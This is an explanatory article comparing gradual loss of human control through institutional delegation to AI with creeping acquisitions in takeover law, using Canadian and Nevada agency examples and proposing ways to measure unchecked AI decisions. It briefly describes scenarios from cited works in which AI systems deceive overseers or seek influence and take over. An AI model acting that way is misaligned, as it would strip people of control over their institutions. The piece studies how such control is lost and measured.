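# Gradual loss of human control as institutions delegate to AI, compared with creeping control in takeover law

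## What gradual loss of control means, and why takeover law is relevant

Gradual loss of control is the possibility that people stop determining what their institutions do because they have handed decisions to AI systems a few at a time. Nobody seizes power. Ministers, directors and officials keep their titles and legal powers, but those powers matter less and less. Company law has long dealt with a similar problem, in which a shareholder buys a company's shares in small lots and ends up controlling the company without ever making an open offer for it.

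Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), shows how the early steps can look. In 2018 it began using statistical models to help officers sort visitor visa applications from China and India, and in January 2022 it added a model for the rest of the world. According to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for its minister, these models also approve the eligibility part of straightforward applications. IRCC extended automatic eligibility approvals in 2021 to spouses applying from inside Canada, in 2022 to some visitors already in the country, and in 2024 to spouses applying from abroad. In all these streams an officer still runs the security and criminal checks and makes the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* lists a system that gives final approval to some applications for electronic travel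 authorisations, a lighter permit than a visa, following rules that officers wrote. Only officers can refuse applications, and IRCC says they "remain accountable for outcomes".

IRCC does not let generative AI support decisions on applications, so the Canadian sequence goes from sorting files to deciding routine points without a stage at which AI drafts decisions. Nevada provides an example of that stage. In early 2026 the state's employment agency was preparing to use a Google tool on appeals over unemployment benefits, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The tool goes through everything from the appeal hearing, checks state law and produces a ruling in about five minutes. A referee, the state employee who conducts the hearing, must then sign it. The contract sets a minimum success rate of 90 per cent, as judged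 by state workers, so the tool could get one ruling in ten wrong and still meet the contract (the agency wants somewhat better). The referee must catch the errors, in a review that the agency expects to take 10 to 30 minutes. But a simple appeal takes only about 10 minutes without AI, so on those appeals the tool saves time only if referees review faster than the agency expects. State senator Skip Daly warned about where that could lead: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

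On this evidence, neither agency has lost control. Canada's officers wrote many of the rules, and the department publishes impact assessments for most of its decision tools. But outsiders already find it hard to see who or what decides. In its briefing, IRCC denies using "intelligent automation", by which it means AI that learns and makes decisions. Yet IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes a tool whose rules come partly from officers and partly from machine learning on past files. The two statements may be compatible if the denial covers only systems that go on learning while in use, but a minister could easily miss that software derived some of the rules. Applicants know even less, and cannot tell whether a human really decided, according to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. The study behind that report, *Is This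 Not Enough?* (2026), compared IRCC's impact assessment for visa sorting with discussions among applicants on Reddit, and found people using one another's experience to work out how the department had reached its decisions.

### Delegation and gradual disempowerment

Delegation here means letting an AI system make a decision, or propose one that people normally accept. How often people accept the proposals affects who has effective control, the practical power to determine what an institution does. Under the statute, Nevada's referees have formal authority, the recognised right to make the decision, however many drafts they accept. They also have effective control if they rewrite a third of the drafts, but not if they sign practically every one, because then the drafts determine the outcomes.

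The definition also covers sorting, though less obviously, when software decides whether a file gets a full review or a quick one. The Government of Canada doesn't treat sorting as a decision of this kind. It requires no impact assessment for tools that neither make nor recommend an administrative decision about a client, and it includes stand-alone sorting tools in that group.

Delegation is not bad in itself, and ministers have always delegated to clerks. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and note that one can lose it at a low level while keeping it at a higher one. A department that no longer looks at each visa application, but can change who qualifies and see the change in the results, has kept control of its policy. The worry is that delegations will add up until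 the department loses control at the higher level too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes this as accumulated delegation, in which each transfer of a decision may be reasonable but together the transfers weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and revise objectives.

Delegation to AI could end in gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over institutions as AI replaces people in many small steps, with no seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) developed the concept, arguing that institutions serve people partly because they need people's work. The paper contrasts this with the more familiar picture of a sudden takeover, in which AI systems with goals of their own outmanoeuvre humanity, perhaps after a period of deception. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly distinguishes "active"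 loss of control, where AI systems work to undermine human oversight, from "passive" loss, where people delegate important decisions and then cannot oversee them, or trust the systems so much that they stop checking them.

Sudden takeover and gradual disempowerment call for different safeguards. A sudden takeover requires a system that has gone wrong, so testing systems and correcting their goals might prevent it. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every system did what its designers intended, which is why Kulveit and colleagues consider such alignment insufficient. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Researchers have nonetheless given most of their attention to active loss of control, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), for example,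 defines both kinds but concentrates on the active one.

### Where the idea came from

Fears that machines will take control from people go back at least to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863. The idea that people could lose control of institutions that still appear to work well is more recent. An early statement of it is *What failure looks like*, a 2019 post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano thought the usual image of catastrophe, in which a malicious system takes its makers by surprise, was probably wrong. He argued that machine learning is good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure over short periods, such as reducing reported crimes, but much less helpful with the harder goals behind them, such as reducing actual crime. As society relies on it more, the measured goals diverge from the real ones. People notice and correct the measures for a while, but eventually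 this becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning.

Christiano called this "going out with a whimper", and stressed that there may be no single point at which people agree that things have gone wrong, since many of them really will be getting richer. In one of the post's examples, investors "own" ever more profitable companies and try to use the profits to affect the world, but their advisers merely persuade them that they have had an effect. The post also describes a more abrupt scenario, in which AI systems seek influence for themselves. Christiano said even this could end quietly, with leaders discovering that "despite their nominal authority" they do not control what their institutions do.

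*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, applies the idea to companies. It sorts risks by who is accountable, starting with cases where nobody in particular is. In its main story for these cases, the "production web", companies adopt software that recommends better business decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their own jobs, and firms that insist on human workers fall behind and close. Meanwhile, quality of life improves in most countries. Eventually a group of automated companies can supply one another with everything they need, and their "concerned and overwhelmed" board members cannot tell whether the companies still serve people. Critch and Russell call this a "gradual handing-over of control", driven by competition for speed.

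These are stories, and their writers present them that way. Christiano remarks that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely. The stories show that gradual loss of control is conceivable, but not that it has begun. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique, adds that the gradual accounts all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The idea has still spread, and CBS News brought it to a general audience in October 2026 with *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

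### How control of a company changes hands

The overwhelmed board members in the production web have full legal power over their companies. Company lawyers might recognise this situation because of how control of a company works.

A company's ownership is divided into shares, and an ordinary share usually carries one vote. Shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the managers who run the business. Whoever can count on a majority of the votes cast can therefore choose the board and, through it, the managers. In a company with thousands of small shareholders, nobody can count on a majority, so the sitting board is more or less in charge.

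A takeover bid is an open offer by someone who wants control of a company to buy shares from all its shareholders. It can be friendly, with the managers' support, or hostile, without it. *Control Transactions* (Davies, Hopt and Ringe, 2017) lists two other ways to acquire control: a private deal with one or a few large shareholders, and purchases on the stock market. It also points out that a merger requires a decision by the company, usually by its board and shareholders together. Buying control through shares requires no such decision, because control passes through private contracts between the buyer and each seller.

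That makes a creeping acquisition possible, in which an investor gains control through a series of small purchases, none of which amounts to a bid. Suppose that shareholders with 55 per cent of a company's votes normally take part in its annual meeting. An investor buys 2 per cent of the shares, then another 2, and after some years holds 28 per cent. Since 28 is more than half of 55, the investor can now pick the board, even though other people own 72 per cent of the company and the purchase that gave the investor control looked just like the earlier ones.

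Lawyers call the others minority shareholders, even when they own most of the shares together, as they do here. Those who sold to the investor got the market price with no premium for control, because they did not know they were selling control. Those who stayed have a controller they never chose, whose interests may differ from theirs. Suppose the investor has the company overpay by $10 million for supplies from another firm that the investor owns outright. The investor gains $10 million through that firm and loses $2.8 million through the 28 per cent stake in the company. The investor's net gain of $7.2 million comes from the other shareholders.

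In an open bid, shareholders would have had some protection. The law firm Slaughter and May's *A Guide to Takeovers in the United Kingdom* (2025) explains that the City Code, the British takeover rulebook, requires equal treatment for all shareholders of the same class and enough information for a properly informed decision. A shareholder who learns of a change of control after it has happened can only keep the shares or sell them at the market price for a company that is now controlled. Legislators have responded by requiring investors to disclose growing stakes and, in many countries, to offer to buy out all other shareholders once their stake reaches a set threshold.

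An agency that automates its work in stages presents a similar difficulty. Each decision concerns a pilot project or a software contract, so nobody has to consider who will control the agency afterwards. Legislators and the public are in the position of the other shareholders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may decrease so subtly that nobody notices before people have ceded authority. It also notes that Kulveit and colleagues made finding the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised a research priority. Writers of takeover rules faced a similar question and had to set numerical thresholds.

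Any parallel between takeovers and AI given without a source is this reference's own. In the nearest published comparison, *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) looks to administrative law, rather than takeover law, for principles on when to hand the governing of AI to AI systems. Company lawyers have written about AI in the boardroom, but with a different concern. *Self-Driving Corporations?* expects AI to replace human directors first in subsidiaries with very limited functions, and is mainly about the harm that a failing algorithm could do to outsiders.

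### Three questions from takeover law

Anyone who writes or applies takeover rules has to determine who has control, who must be told of a change in control and when, and whether the others can still take it back. The same questions apply when institutions delegate to AI.

Even for companies, there is no agreed way to decide who has control when no one holds an outright majority. *How to Evaluate Non Majority Control* (Laster, 2026) finds two schools among judges in Delaware, whose courts decide much of American company law. One school looked at control over the board, counted little besides voting power, and in effect ignored stakes below 35 per cent. The other looked at control over what the company does. The first school would probably not have treated the investor with 28 per cent as having control, but the second might have. The same disagreement can arise over a government agency. On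 paper, the referee decides every appeal in Nevada, but we would have to look at what happens to the drafts to know whether that is true in practice.

A disclosure rule needs a triggering event, which can be something other than a share purchase. *control capture and competition* (2026), an essay on American antitrust law, argues that one firm can capture control of another by contract, without buying it, and that such a contract should require a filing with the government. This is closer to the case of AI than a share purchase is, because an agency that hands its drafting to a vendor signs a contract and sells no shares.

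Whether the others can take control back also depends on timing. *Disproportionate Influence* notes that courts have let boards guard against creeping control with "poison pills", which typically dilute the stake of any shareholder who crosses a set level. Such defences also protect the managers already in place, who, according to Davies and colleagues, are freer to entrench themselves before a bid than after one arrives. For AI, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent disempowerment to exclude dependence or temporary delegation, as long as people keep a realistic means of restoring their influence. Nevada's referees wrote their own rulings until now and could presumably do so again next month. It is much less clear that they could after the agency had spent ten years hiring referees who had never written one.

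## How to tell who is in control

Company lawyers treat control as a matter of degree. Varottil (2015), in *Comparative Takeover Regulation and the Concept of ‘Control’*, distinguishes six kinds of control by how many votes a shareholder has and what those votes allow the shareholder to do. The last column of the table adds the nearest counterpart in an agency that uses AI.

| Kind of control | Share of votes | What it allows | Nearest counterpart with AI |
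|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 100% | Running the company in any way the holder likes | The system makes every decision and nobody can step in |
| Special majority | 75% or two-thirds | Passing the major decisions that need a special resolution | The system's proposals settle the agency's rules as well as its cases |
| Legal | More than 50% | Appointing and removing directors | The agency gives the system the final decision |
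| De facto | Less than 50% | Choosing the board in practice, because the other shareholders are scattered and passive | Officials have the final decision but sign almost anything the system proposes |
| Negative | More than 25% or one-third | Blocking special resolutions | The system can hold up a case but cannot decide it |
| Management | No large shareholder | Managers run the company by default | Whoever configures the system decides, because nobody else takes an interest |

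Anyone can establish absolute, special-majority or legal control by counting votes. De facto control is harder to establish because it depends on what the other shareholders do. Contracts can also make control harder to identify. Varottil gives the example of a shareholder with 20 per cent, too little to block a special resolution, who obtains a veto through an agreement with the other shareholders. A software vendor could similarly gain influence if its contract with an agency lets it change a model without the agency's consent.

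Canada's system for electronic travel authorisations belongs in the row for legal control, but only for the approvals it may give. It cannot refuse anyone, so it has no veto. The row to check for Nevada's drafting tool is de facto control.

### Why a minority can control a company

Suppose one shareholder has 30 per cent of the votes and seven others have 10 per cent each. The large shareholder backs a resolution that needs more than half the votes. Everyone votes, and each of the seven decides by tossing a coin, so there are 128 equally likely outcomes. The large shareholder needs support from at least three of the seven, and gets it in 99 of the 128 cases, or 77 per cent. In 21 cases exactly two support the resolution, and the vote is tied. The large shareholder is outvoted in the other 8.

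If a thousand tiny shareholders hold equal parts of the same 70 per cent, the large shareholder needs the votes of 286 of them for a majority. If each votes by coin toss, about 500 will side with the large shareholder, with a standard deviation of about 16. Fewer than 286 would be more than 13 standard deviations below the average, so the large shareholder wins practically every time with the same 30 per cent.

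Voting theorists have turned this kind of counting into indices of power. Lionel Penrose, in *The Elementary Statistics of Majority Voting* (1946), measured a voter's power by the chance that their vote decides the result. The lawyer John Banzhaf proposed much the same measure in *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work* (1965). If seven other shareholders hold 10 per cent each, the one with 30 per cent is decisive in 91 cases out of 128 and each of the others in 21. The large shareholder therefore has three times as many votes as each of the others but more than four times as much power. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik's 1954 index instead assumes that voters join a coalition one by one in random order, and counts how often each voter turns it from losing to winning. It gives the large shareholder 37.5 per cent of the total power.

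Unlike the shareholders in the coin-tossing model, real shareholders don't vote at random, and many don't vote at all. Prentice, in *Take-Over Bids*, describes a case from 1971 in which a trust held half the shares of the hotel company Trust Houses Forte and had declared that it would not vote them on a takeover. A bidder could therefore get voting control with half of the remaining shares, about a quarter of the company. But shareholders who agree with each other can also outvote a large block, which would almost never happen if they voted at random.

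A drafting tool resembles the large shareholder because it leans the same way in every similar case. If forty referees each rewrite the odd draft for their own reasons, their changes will tend to cancel out, and the totals will reflect the tool's leanings. But if the referees all think the tool is too harsh on people who left a job because of ill health, they can change the totals. The analogy is imperfect because a referee can overrule the tool in any single case, whereas a small shareholder cannot overrule anyone.

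### A number or a finding of fact

A legislator who imposes duties on whoever controls a company, such as the duty to bid for everyone else's shares, has to choose how to decide who has control. Under a numerical test, a shareholder has control if they hold a set percentage of the votes. Under a factual test, a regulator or court examines the particular company. According to Varottil, most countries use a numerical test, usually set between 30 and 33.33 per cent, though the range is 20 to 50. Brazil, Indonesia and Spain use factual tests, and India combines a factual test with a numerical one.

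In the 1972 edition of Britain's City Code, as Prentice explains, Rule 34 applied to anyone who bought a block of shares that conferred "effective control", with no percentage specified. Rule 35 applied to anyone who reached 40 per cent through any series of purchases. Prentice thought it impossible to say precisely when effective control passes, because this depends on how widely the shares are spread and how much interest shareholders take in the company. The staff of the Takeover Panel, which administers the Code, still normally used 30 per cent as the threshold for Rule 34.

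A dispute over an engineering company soon showed that the 30 per cent threshold could be a poor test of control. The Takeover Panel's *The Weyburn Engineering Company Limited* (1973) recounts how two investors, Royston and Buckner, held about 15 per cent of Weyburn in June 1972 and were negotiating to buy another 16 per cent from a single holder. The Panel's staff told Buckner that reaching 30 per cent this way would mean bidding for the whole company, so the investors and their associates bought slightly less and stopped at 29.75 per cent. In September they demanded three seats on the board, and in November they lost the shareholder vote. Holders of 87 per cent of the shares voted, and about 47 per cent of all shares were voted against the investors. They would have won easily if the other voters had split evenly, but roughly four-fifths of the votes they did not hold themselves went against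 them.

By March 1973 the group had 39.3 per cent. The Panel's staff ruled that the group must be assumed to have effective control and had to make an offer for the remaining shares. Weyburn objected that 39 per cent was not enough to control this company, whose shareholders lived close together and were loyal to the board. After the offer the group had about 45 per cent and demanded the seats again, and the board refused again. The group did not pass 50 per cent until July.

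The Panel conceded that control might really have changed hands only then. It wrote that one could find the true point at which control passes in any company only by "putting the matter to the test of an actual vote". It admitted that the 30 per cent rule might be "artificial and arbitrary", but defended it because the Panel had to treat companies objectively and the rule usually matched reality. It would not apply the rule where, for instance, another shareholder had more than 30 per cent.

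The Code then came to define control as 30 per cent of the votes, whether or not the holding gives de facto control, as Armour and Skeel record in *Who Writes the Rules for Hostile Takeovers?* (2007). Varottil attributes the change to severe concerns about the ambiguity of a factual test, and notes that Hong Kong, Austria, Belgium and Italy later did the same. The Takeover Panel's *Report on the Years ended 31st March, 1975 and 1976* (1976) described "a multitude of problems" over possible duties to bid under Rule 34, and a new edition of the Code in April 1976 gave detailed guidance on interpreting the rule. The Panel's *The Kaduna Syndicate Limited* (1977) refers to the rule's "strict requirements" for a group with more than 30 per cent, although the staff had decided to waive the duty to bid in that case.

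Applying a numerical threshold still requires fact-finding. In *Saint Piran Limited* (1980), the Takeover Panel had to establish who really controlled a 34 per cent stake before it could apply the threshold, and found that the company's former chairman still controlled much of it. The Panel has continued to prefer measures of size, however. Its *RS 2021/1* (2022) sets out a proposal for cases in which someone takes over company A and thereby gains A's controlling stake in company B. The existing rule could require a bid for B if the stake was a large part of A's value, or if acquiring it was a significant purpose of the deal. The proposal dropped the purpose test and lowered the size test from 50 to 30 per cent.

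The main weakness of a numerical threshold is that people can stay just below it, as Royston and Buckner did. Varottil describes an acquirer who holds 29.9 per cent, faces no other large shareholder and can in practice choose the board without having to make the other shareholders an offer. The right threshold also depends on how widely shares are spread, and in theory it should be low where they are widely spread. But Varottil finds Britain's 30 per cent rather high for such a country, and India's 25 per cent oddly low for one where large holdings are common.

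Countries with factual tests of control differ on which facts count. Some look at whether a shareholder has a right to choose most of the board, and others at whether the shareholder is able to. In Spain, someone who appoints more than half the directors within 24 months of buying shares has control. India and Indonesia also count power over management or policy, however someone acquired it. That makes the rules harder to avoid, but it can also catch an investor who negotiated a few vetoes for protection and never wanted to run the company.

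Rules on delegation to AI would face the same choice. Suppose an agency had to report once AI proposed half its decisions. To avoid this, it could describe some of the proposals as sorting, which Canada's impact assessment rules already treat separately. A rule based on whether officials still determined the outcomes would be harder to evade, but two honest inspectors might disagree about the answer. The Panel's remark about an actual vote suggests a way to check, which is to give officials a reason to disagree with the system and see whether they do.

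### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of the gap between the right to decide (formal authority) and influence over the decision (real authority). A principal, such as a board of directors, hires an agent, such as a manager, to look into several possible projects. The projects all look alike until someone investigates, and for each party at least one would be very bad. The principal learns everything about the projects with probability E and otherwise learns nothing. The agent learns everything with probability e and otherwise learns nothing. Each chooses how much effort to make and, all else equal, prefers to make less.

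The principal has formal authority and can always overrule the agent. An informed principal picks the project that is best for the principal, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent is informed, the principal accepts the agent's proposal, because choosing blindly could be disastrous and the agent's favourite is on average better than nothing. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. The agent therefore has real authority when only the agent is informed, which has probability (1 − E)e, where E is the probability that the principal is informed and e is the probability that the agent is.

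Suppose e = 0.9 and the principal is informed in 80 per cent of cases (E = 0.8). The agent then has real authority in 0.2 × 0.9, or 18 per cent, of cases. If the principal becomes so busy that E falls to 0.1, the agent's real authority rises to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. Formal authority has not changed, so an outsider who compared the company's rules before and after would find no difference.

How much this costs the principal depends on how far the two parties want the same thing. Aghion and Tirole write B for the principal's profit from the best project and α for the fraction of it that the principal can expect from the agent's favourite. Leaving out the cost of effort, the principal's expected profit is then

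EB + (1 − E)eαB.

If α is 0.9, the fall in E from 0.8 to 0.1 reduces expected profit from 0.96B to 0.83B, but the principal saves a lot of effort, so letting the agent decide might well be sensible. If α is 0.5, expected profit falls from 0.89B to about 0.51B. The agent's real authority rises by the same amount in both cases, so a large shift in real authority is not evidence of harm on its own.

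Besides overload, Aghion and Tirole discuss two other causes of such a shift. Urgent decisions leave the principal no time to investigate, and when an agent answers to several superiors, each of them finds it harder to intervene. Control also depends on whether the principal investigates alongside the agent or waits for the agent's report. Waiting saves work, but Aghion and Tirole observe that company directors and outside thesis examiners who get involved only once the documents arrive usually have to accept them. Nevada's referees are better placed because they know the case from the hearing before they see a draft. The state would lose much of this protection if it gave the drafts to people who had not been at the hearing, even if the rules on who signs stayed the same.

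The model needs some adjustment to fit AI. Its agent departs from the principal's wishes out of self-interest, such as wanting a better career or an easier project, but a drafting tool can depart from what the agency wants simply because its training data came from another state's law. An agent in the model who has learned nothing admits it and recommends doing nothing, but a drafting tool may produce a confident ruling anyway. If uninformed reviewers sign whatever they get, the tool determines the outcome in all 1 − E of those cases. With E at 0.1, that is 90 per cent of cases instead of 81, and the rulings in the extra 9 per cent are guesses.

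Aghion and Tirole's principal benefits from giving up authority because an agent who expects to get his way works harder to find good projects. Software doesn't need this encouragement, but the people who work with it do. In Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans's *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a principal can give a decision either to a person or to an AI system. People have less reason to study a case if the system will probably decide it. A principal who wants them to make the effort may therefore give them authority even where the AI's choices are closer to what the principal wants, and may even invest less in making the AI reliable. By the same logic, a better drafting tool could lower E without changing anyone's workload, because reviewers find that careful review is rarely worth the effort.

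### Shadow directors

Under British law, a person who runs a company without sitting on its board can owe duties to the company much as a director does. Section 251 of the Companies Act 2006 defines a shadow director as a person on whose directions or instructions the directors are "accustomed to act". The directors must follow the person's wishes habitually, not just once, and the person needs no particular title.

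In the *Deverell* case, reported in 2001, the Court of Appeal read the definition of a shadow director broadly. The court held that the definition is meant to identify people with real influence over a company's affairs. That influence need not extend to everything the company does, and the directors need not have given up all judgement of their own. Even advice can count as a direction if the directors habitually act on it. But under the Act, nobody becomes a shadow director merely because the board acts on advice they give in a professional capacity. Without this exception, a solicitor or accountant whose advice the board regularly followed could count as a shadow director.

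This test is hard to apply to AI because a shadow director has to be a person, and the law does not regard software as one. A board that adopted every recommendation of an AI system for ten years would not have a shadow director for that reason alone. The vendor is a legal person, but it will usually know nothing of the particular recommendations, which makes it hard to call them its instructions. It might also argue that it only does what a professional adviser does. A vendor that adjusted the system to steer its customers' decisions would have a much weaker case. Otherwise, the directors remain responsible for what they sign, and the law treats no one as a shadow director.

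The idea of a habit is still useful for AI because it concerns what officials do with an AI's proposals over a long period, rather than what their job descriptions say. The difficulty is that directors may follow an adviser every time because they have stopped thinking, or because they consider each piece of advice and find it good. Company law settles the matter with an exception based on the adviser's profession, but there is no equally simple way to settle it for a drafting tool.

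### Oversight and control

Many rules on AI require human oversight without making clear whether the human must be able to stop a decision. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) find that regulators and researchers often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. They suggest reserving "control" for operational measures that people take before or during a system's work to prevent failures. "Oversight" would then mean setting policy or reviewing the work afterwards, mainly to detect and correct failures and create incentives to avoid them. For example, a Nevada referee who reads a draft before it becomes a ruling exercises control, while a supervisor who audits fifty of last month's rulings exercises oversight and can at most correct them and prevent the next mistake.

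Oversight can also be preventive, for example when testers attack a system before launch to find its weaknesses. Manheim and Homewood point out that this depends on control too, since somebody has to act on what the testers find.

They take their definition of control from the economist Edward Herman, who called it the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Varottil quotes the definition at greater length, including Herman's point that control can work directly or through influence on the people who make the immediate decisions. The longer version matters for AI because a drafting tool has only this indirect influence. It cannot issue a ruling, but it may shape the ruling that the referee issues.

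Having a person in the process doesn't guarantee human control. Manheim and Homewood describe processes in which a person approves decisions a computer has already made, but only to tick a box, and the rest of the process isn't designed to take account of their judgement. They accept that human review can work, but want whoever relies on it to explain why it works in that particular setting. The label given to human review proves little either way. In one of their examples, managers can describe the human inspectors at the end of a factory's automated production line as separate oversight of the line or as part of one larger system with a human in it, though the inspectors do the same work in both cases.

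Chin and colleagues offer a more practical check. One part of control, in their account, is a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. The loop fails if a reviewer doesn't notice that a draft misstates the evidence, notices but trusts the tool more than their own reading, or has no time to write a replacement. Their definition of control also excludes goals that would be met regardless. A reviewer who wants the result the tool was going to produce anyway will get it, so to tell whether the reviewer is in control, one has to know what would have happened if they had wanted something else.

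### Measuring how much goes unchecked

The obvious measure is the override rate, the share of AI proposals that reviewers change or reject. A high rate suggests that people are exercising judgement, but a low rate could mean either that reviewers have stopped checking or that the AI is usually right. The same ambiguity appears in Aghion and Tirole's model, where the principal accepts the agent's proposal both when the principal knows nothing and when the principal is fully informed and agrees.

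A minister cannot tell from the override rate alone how many wrong decisions an agency issues. Suppose two agencies each receive 10,000 AI drafts a year, and their reviewers never reject a correct one. In the first, the tool gets 200 drafts wrong and reviewers catch 70 per cent of the errors, which makes 140 overrides. In the second, it gets 560 wrong and reviewers catch 25 per cent, which also makes 140. Both agencies report an override rate of 1.4 per cent, but the first issues 60 wrong decisions and the second issues 420.

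An agency can separate the two explanations by planting errors. It inserts a known kind of mistake, such as a wrong date or a misapplied rule, into some drafts, sends them to reviewers among the ordinary work, and withdraws them before they affect anybody. The fraction that reviewers catch doesn't depend on how often the tool itself makes mistakes. This comes close to what the Takeover Panel meant by an actual vote, because reviewers now have drafts they should reject.

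The catch rate becomes more informative in combination with the amount of work the AI does. The unchecked share, a measure proposed here, is the share of an institution's decisions that AI makes or proposes, multiplied by the fraction of AI errors that reviewers miss:

unchecked share = AI's share of decisions × (1 − catch rate).

Suppose AI proposes 40 per cent of an agency's decisions, and reviewers catch 70 per cent of planted errors. They miss the other 30 per cent, so the unchecked share is 0.4 × 0.3, or 12 per cent. A few years later, AI proposes 80 per cent of the decisions and the catch rate has fallen to 25 per cent, so the unchecked share is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 per cent. The unchecked share has grown fivefold because AI's share has doubled and reviewers miss errors two and a half times as often. Where AI decides a point and nobody reviews it, as may happen with some of Canada's automatic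 eligibility approvals, the catch rate is zero and AI's whole share counts as unchecked.

A rising unchecked share doesn't mean that decisions are getting worse. Suppose the agency makes 10,000 decisions a year, and the tool's error rate falls from 2 per cent of its proposals to 0.2 per cent. At the start it makes 80 errors in 4,000 proposals, and reviewers miss 24. Later it makes 16 errors in 8,000 proposals, and reviewers miss 12. The number of uncorrected AI errors halves even though the agency checks far less. But if an update then pushes the error rate back up to 2 per cent, the tool makes 160 errors and reviewers miss 120. The unchecked share measures how far the results depend on the system staying accurate, so it could serve as a basis for thresholds even in an agency with an excellent record.

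Most of the measure's weak points lie in the catch rate. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, especially if the tool's real mistakes are plausible and well written. Reviewers who know a test is under way will look harder. Small tests are also imprecise. If reviewers catch 5 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 50 per cent, while catching 50 of 200 would narrow the range to about 19 to 32 per cent. The unchecked share covers only individual decisions. Officials who catch every error in a visa file may still have no say in the rules the system applies, which is a loss of control at a higher level.

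Reviewers can also raise their catch rate without improving their judgement, by rejecting more drafts. Someone who rejected 70 per cent of drafts at random would catch about 70 per cent of the planted errors, so an agency has to record how often its reviewers reject drafts without errors.

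## How takeover law treats control acquired in small steps

In Britain, an investor who reaches 30 per cent of a company's votes must offer to buy everyone else's shares. Rule 9 of the City Code imposes this duty, called the mandatory bid, however slowly the investor built the stake. *UK* (2008), a post on the legal blog Corporate Law and Governance, reproduces the rule as it then stood, covering shares acquired "whether by a series of transactions over a period of time or not".

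### The British mandatory bid

Take a company with 100 million shares. An investor has built up 29 million of them over several years, and has paid as much as £5 a share in the past twelve months. The price falls to £4.50 and the investor buys another million shares for £4.5 million. The investor now has 30 per cent and must make a cash offer for the other 70 million shares. As Varottil and Wan (2021), in *The Divergent Designs of Mandatory Takeovers in Asia*, explain, the offer must at least match the highest price the investor paid in the twelve months before announcing it. That means £5 a share, so the investor must be ready to spend £350 million. (The Code counts the holdings of investors who act together as one, so splitting the purchases among friends would not help.)

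The other shareholders can accept the offer or keep their shares. If few accept, the investor may still have less than half the votes. Under a second part of the rule, anyone with between 30 and 50 per cent who buys any more shares must bid for all the rest, according to the law firm Wedlake Bell's *Navigating the Takeover Code* (2026). Someone with 34 per cent therefore cannot creep to 51 without making such a bid. The duty ends above 50 per cent, since the investor already has a majority.

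The other shareholders can also vote to waive the bid, which lawyers call a whitewash. This usually happens when a company needs money and wants to issue new shares that would take an investor past 30 per cent. If the independent shareholders, meaning those with no interest in the deal, approve it in advance, the Takeover Panel normally doesn't require the investor to bid. Varottil and Wan mention one other significant exception, for a company in such trouble that it needs new capital immediately.

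### Reasons for the rule, and its cost

Varottil and Wan write that the mandatory bid is meant to let all shareholders share in the price paid for control and to give them a way out. Without the rule, a buyer could pay a high price to one large shareholder and nothing to anybody else. The rule makes the buyer offer everyone the same price, and it lets the other shareholders sell before they find out how the new controller will behave. In the earlier example of the overpriced supplies, they could have sold before the company bought them. Shareholders who expect no later offer may also sell early at a poor price for fear of being left behind, and a guaranteed exit makes it safer for them to wait.

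The British rule applies whether or not the new controller intends harm, so nobody has to prove bad intentions, but good buyers must bear the cost of a bid as well as bad ones. American law has no such duty to bid. It restricts some sales by controlling shareholders, such as a sale to a buyer likely to loot the company, and courts judge each case afterwards on its facts.

Critics object that this cost prevents useful takeovers. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel gave an example in 1982, quoted in da Silva Rosa, Kingsbury and Yermack's *Evaluating Creeping Acquisitions* (2015). A controlling shareholder enjoys perks worth $10, and a buyer could gain $15 by abolishing them. If the buyer pays the controlling shareholder a premium of $11, everyone is better off. But if the controlling shareholder owns half the company and the buyer must pay the same premium on every share, even a $10 premium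 for the controlling shareholder means paying $20 in all, which is more than the buyer would gain. The buyer walks away, and the controlling shareholder keeps the perks at the company's expense.

It is hard to establish how often this happens. Varottil and Wan report that two leading theorists, Lucian Bebchuk and Marcel Kahan, concluded that a mandatory bid rule blocks some harmful changes of control and some beneficial ones, and that neither approach is better in general. Da Silva Rosa and colleagues cite two studies that link Australia's 20 per cent threshold to fewer mergers and acquisitions than in Britain, where the threshold is higher. That fits the objection, though the two countries differ in other ways.

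People who depend on a government agency cannot sell their stake in it. Their closest equivalent to exit would be a right to have a person decide their case without the AI system's proposal. The closest equivalent to a whitewash, in which independent shareholders vote to waive a mandatory bid, would be a vote by people who neither run nor sell the system, held before the agency expands its use.

### Countries that allow creeping

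Several countries let a shareholder who is already above the threshold buy a little more each year without making a takeover bid. The last column of the table shows how long a shareholder would take to get from the threshold to 50 per cent at the fastest permitted rate.

| Country | Threshold | Permitted increase without a bid | Time from threshold to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 20% | 3 points every six months | 5 years |
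| India | 25% | 5 points each financial year | 5 years |
| Hong Kong | 30% | 2 points in twelve months | 10 years |
| China | 30% | 2 points in twelve months | 10 years |
| Singapore | 30% | 1 point in six months | 10 years |
| Britain until 1998 | 30% | 1 point in twelve months | 20 years |
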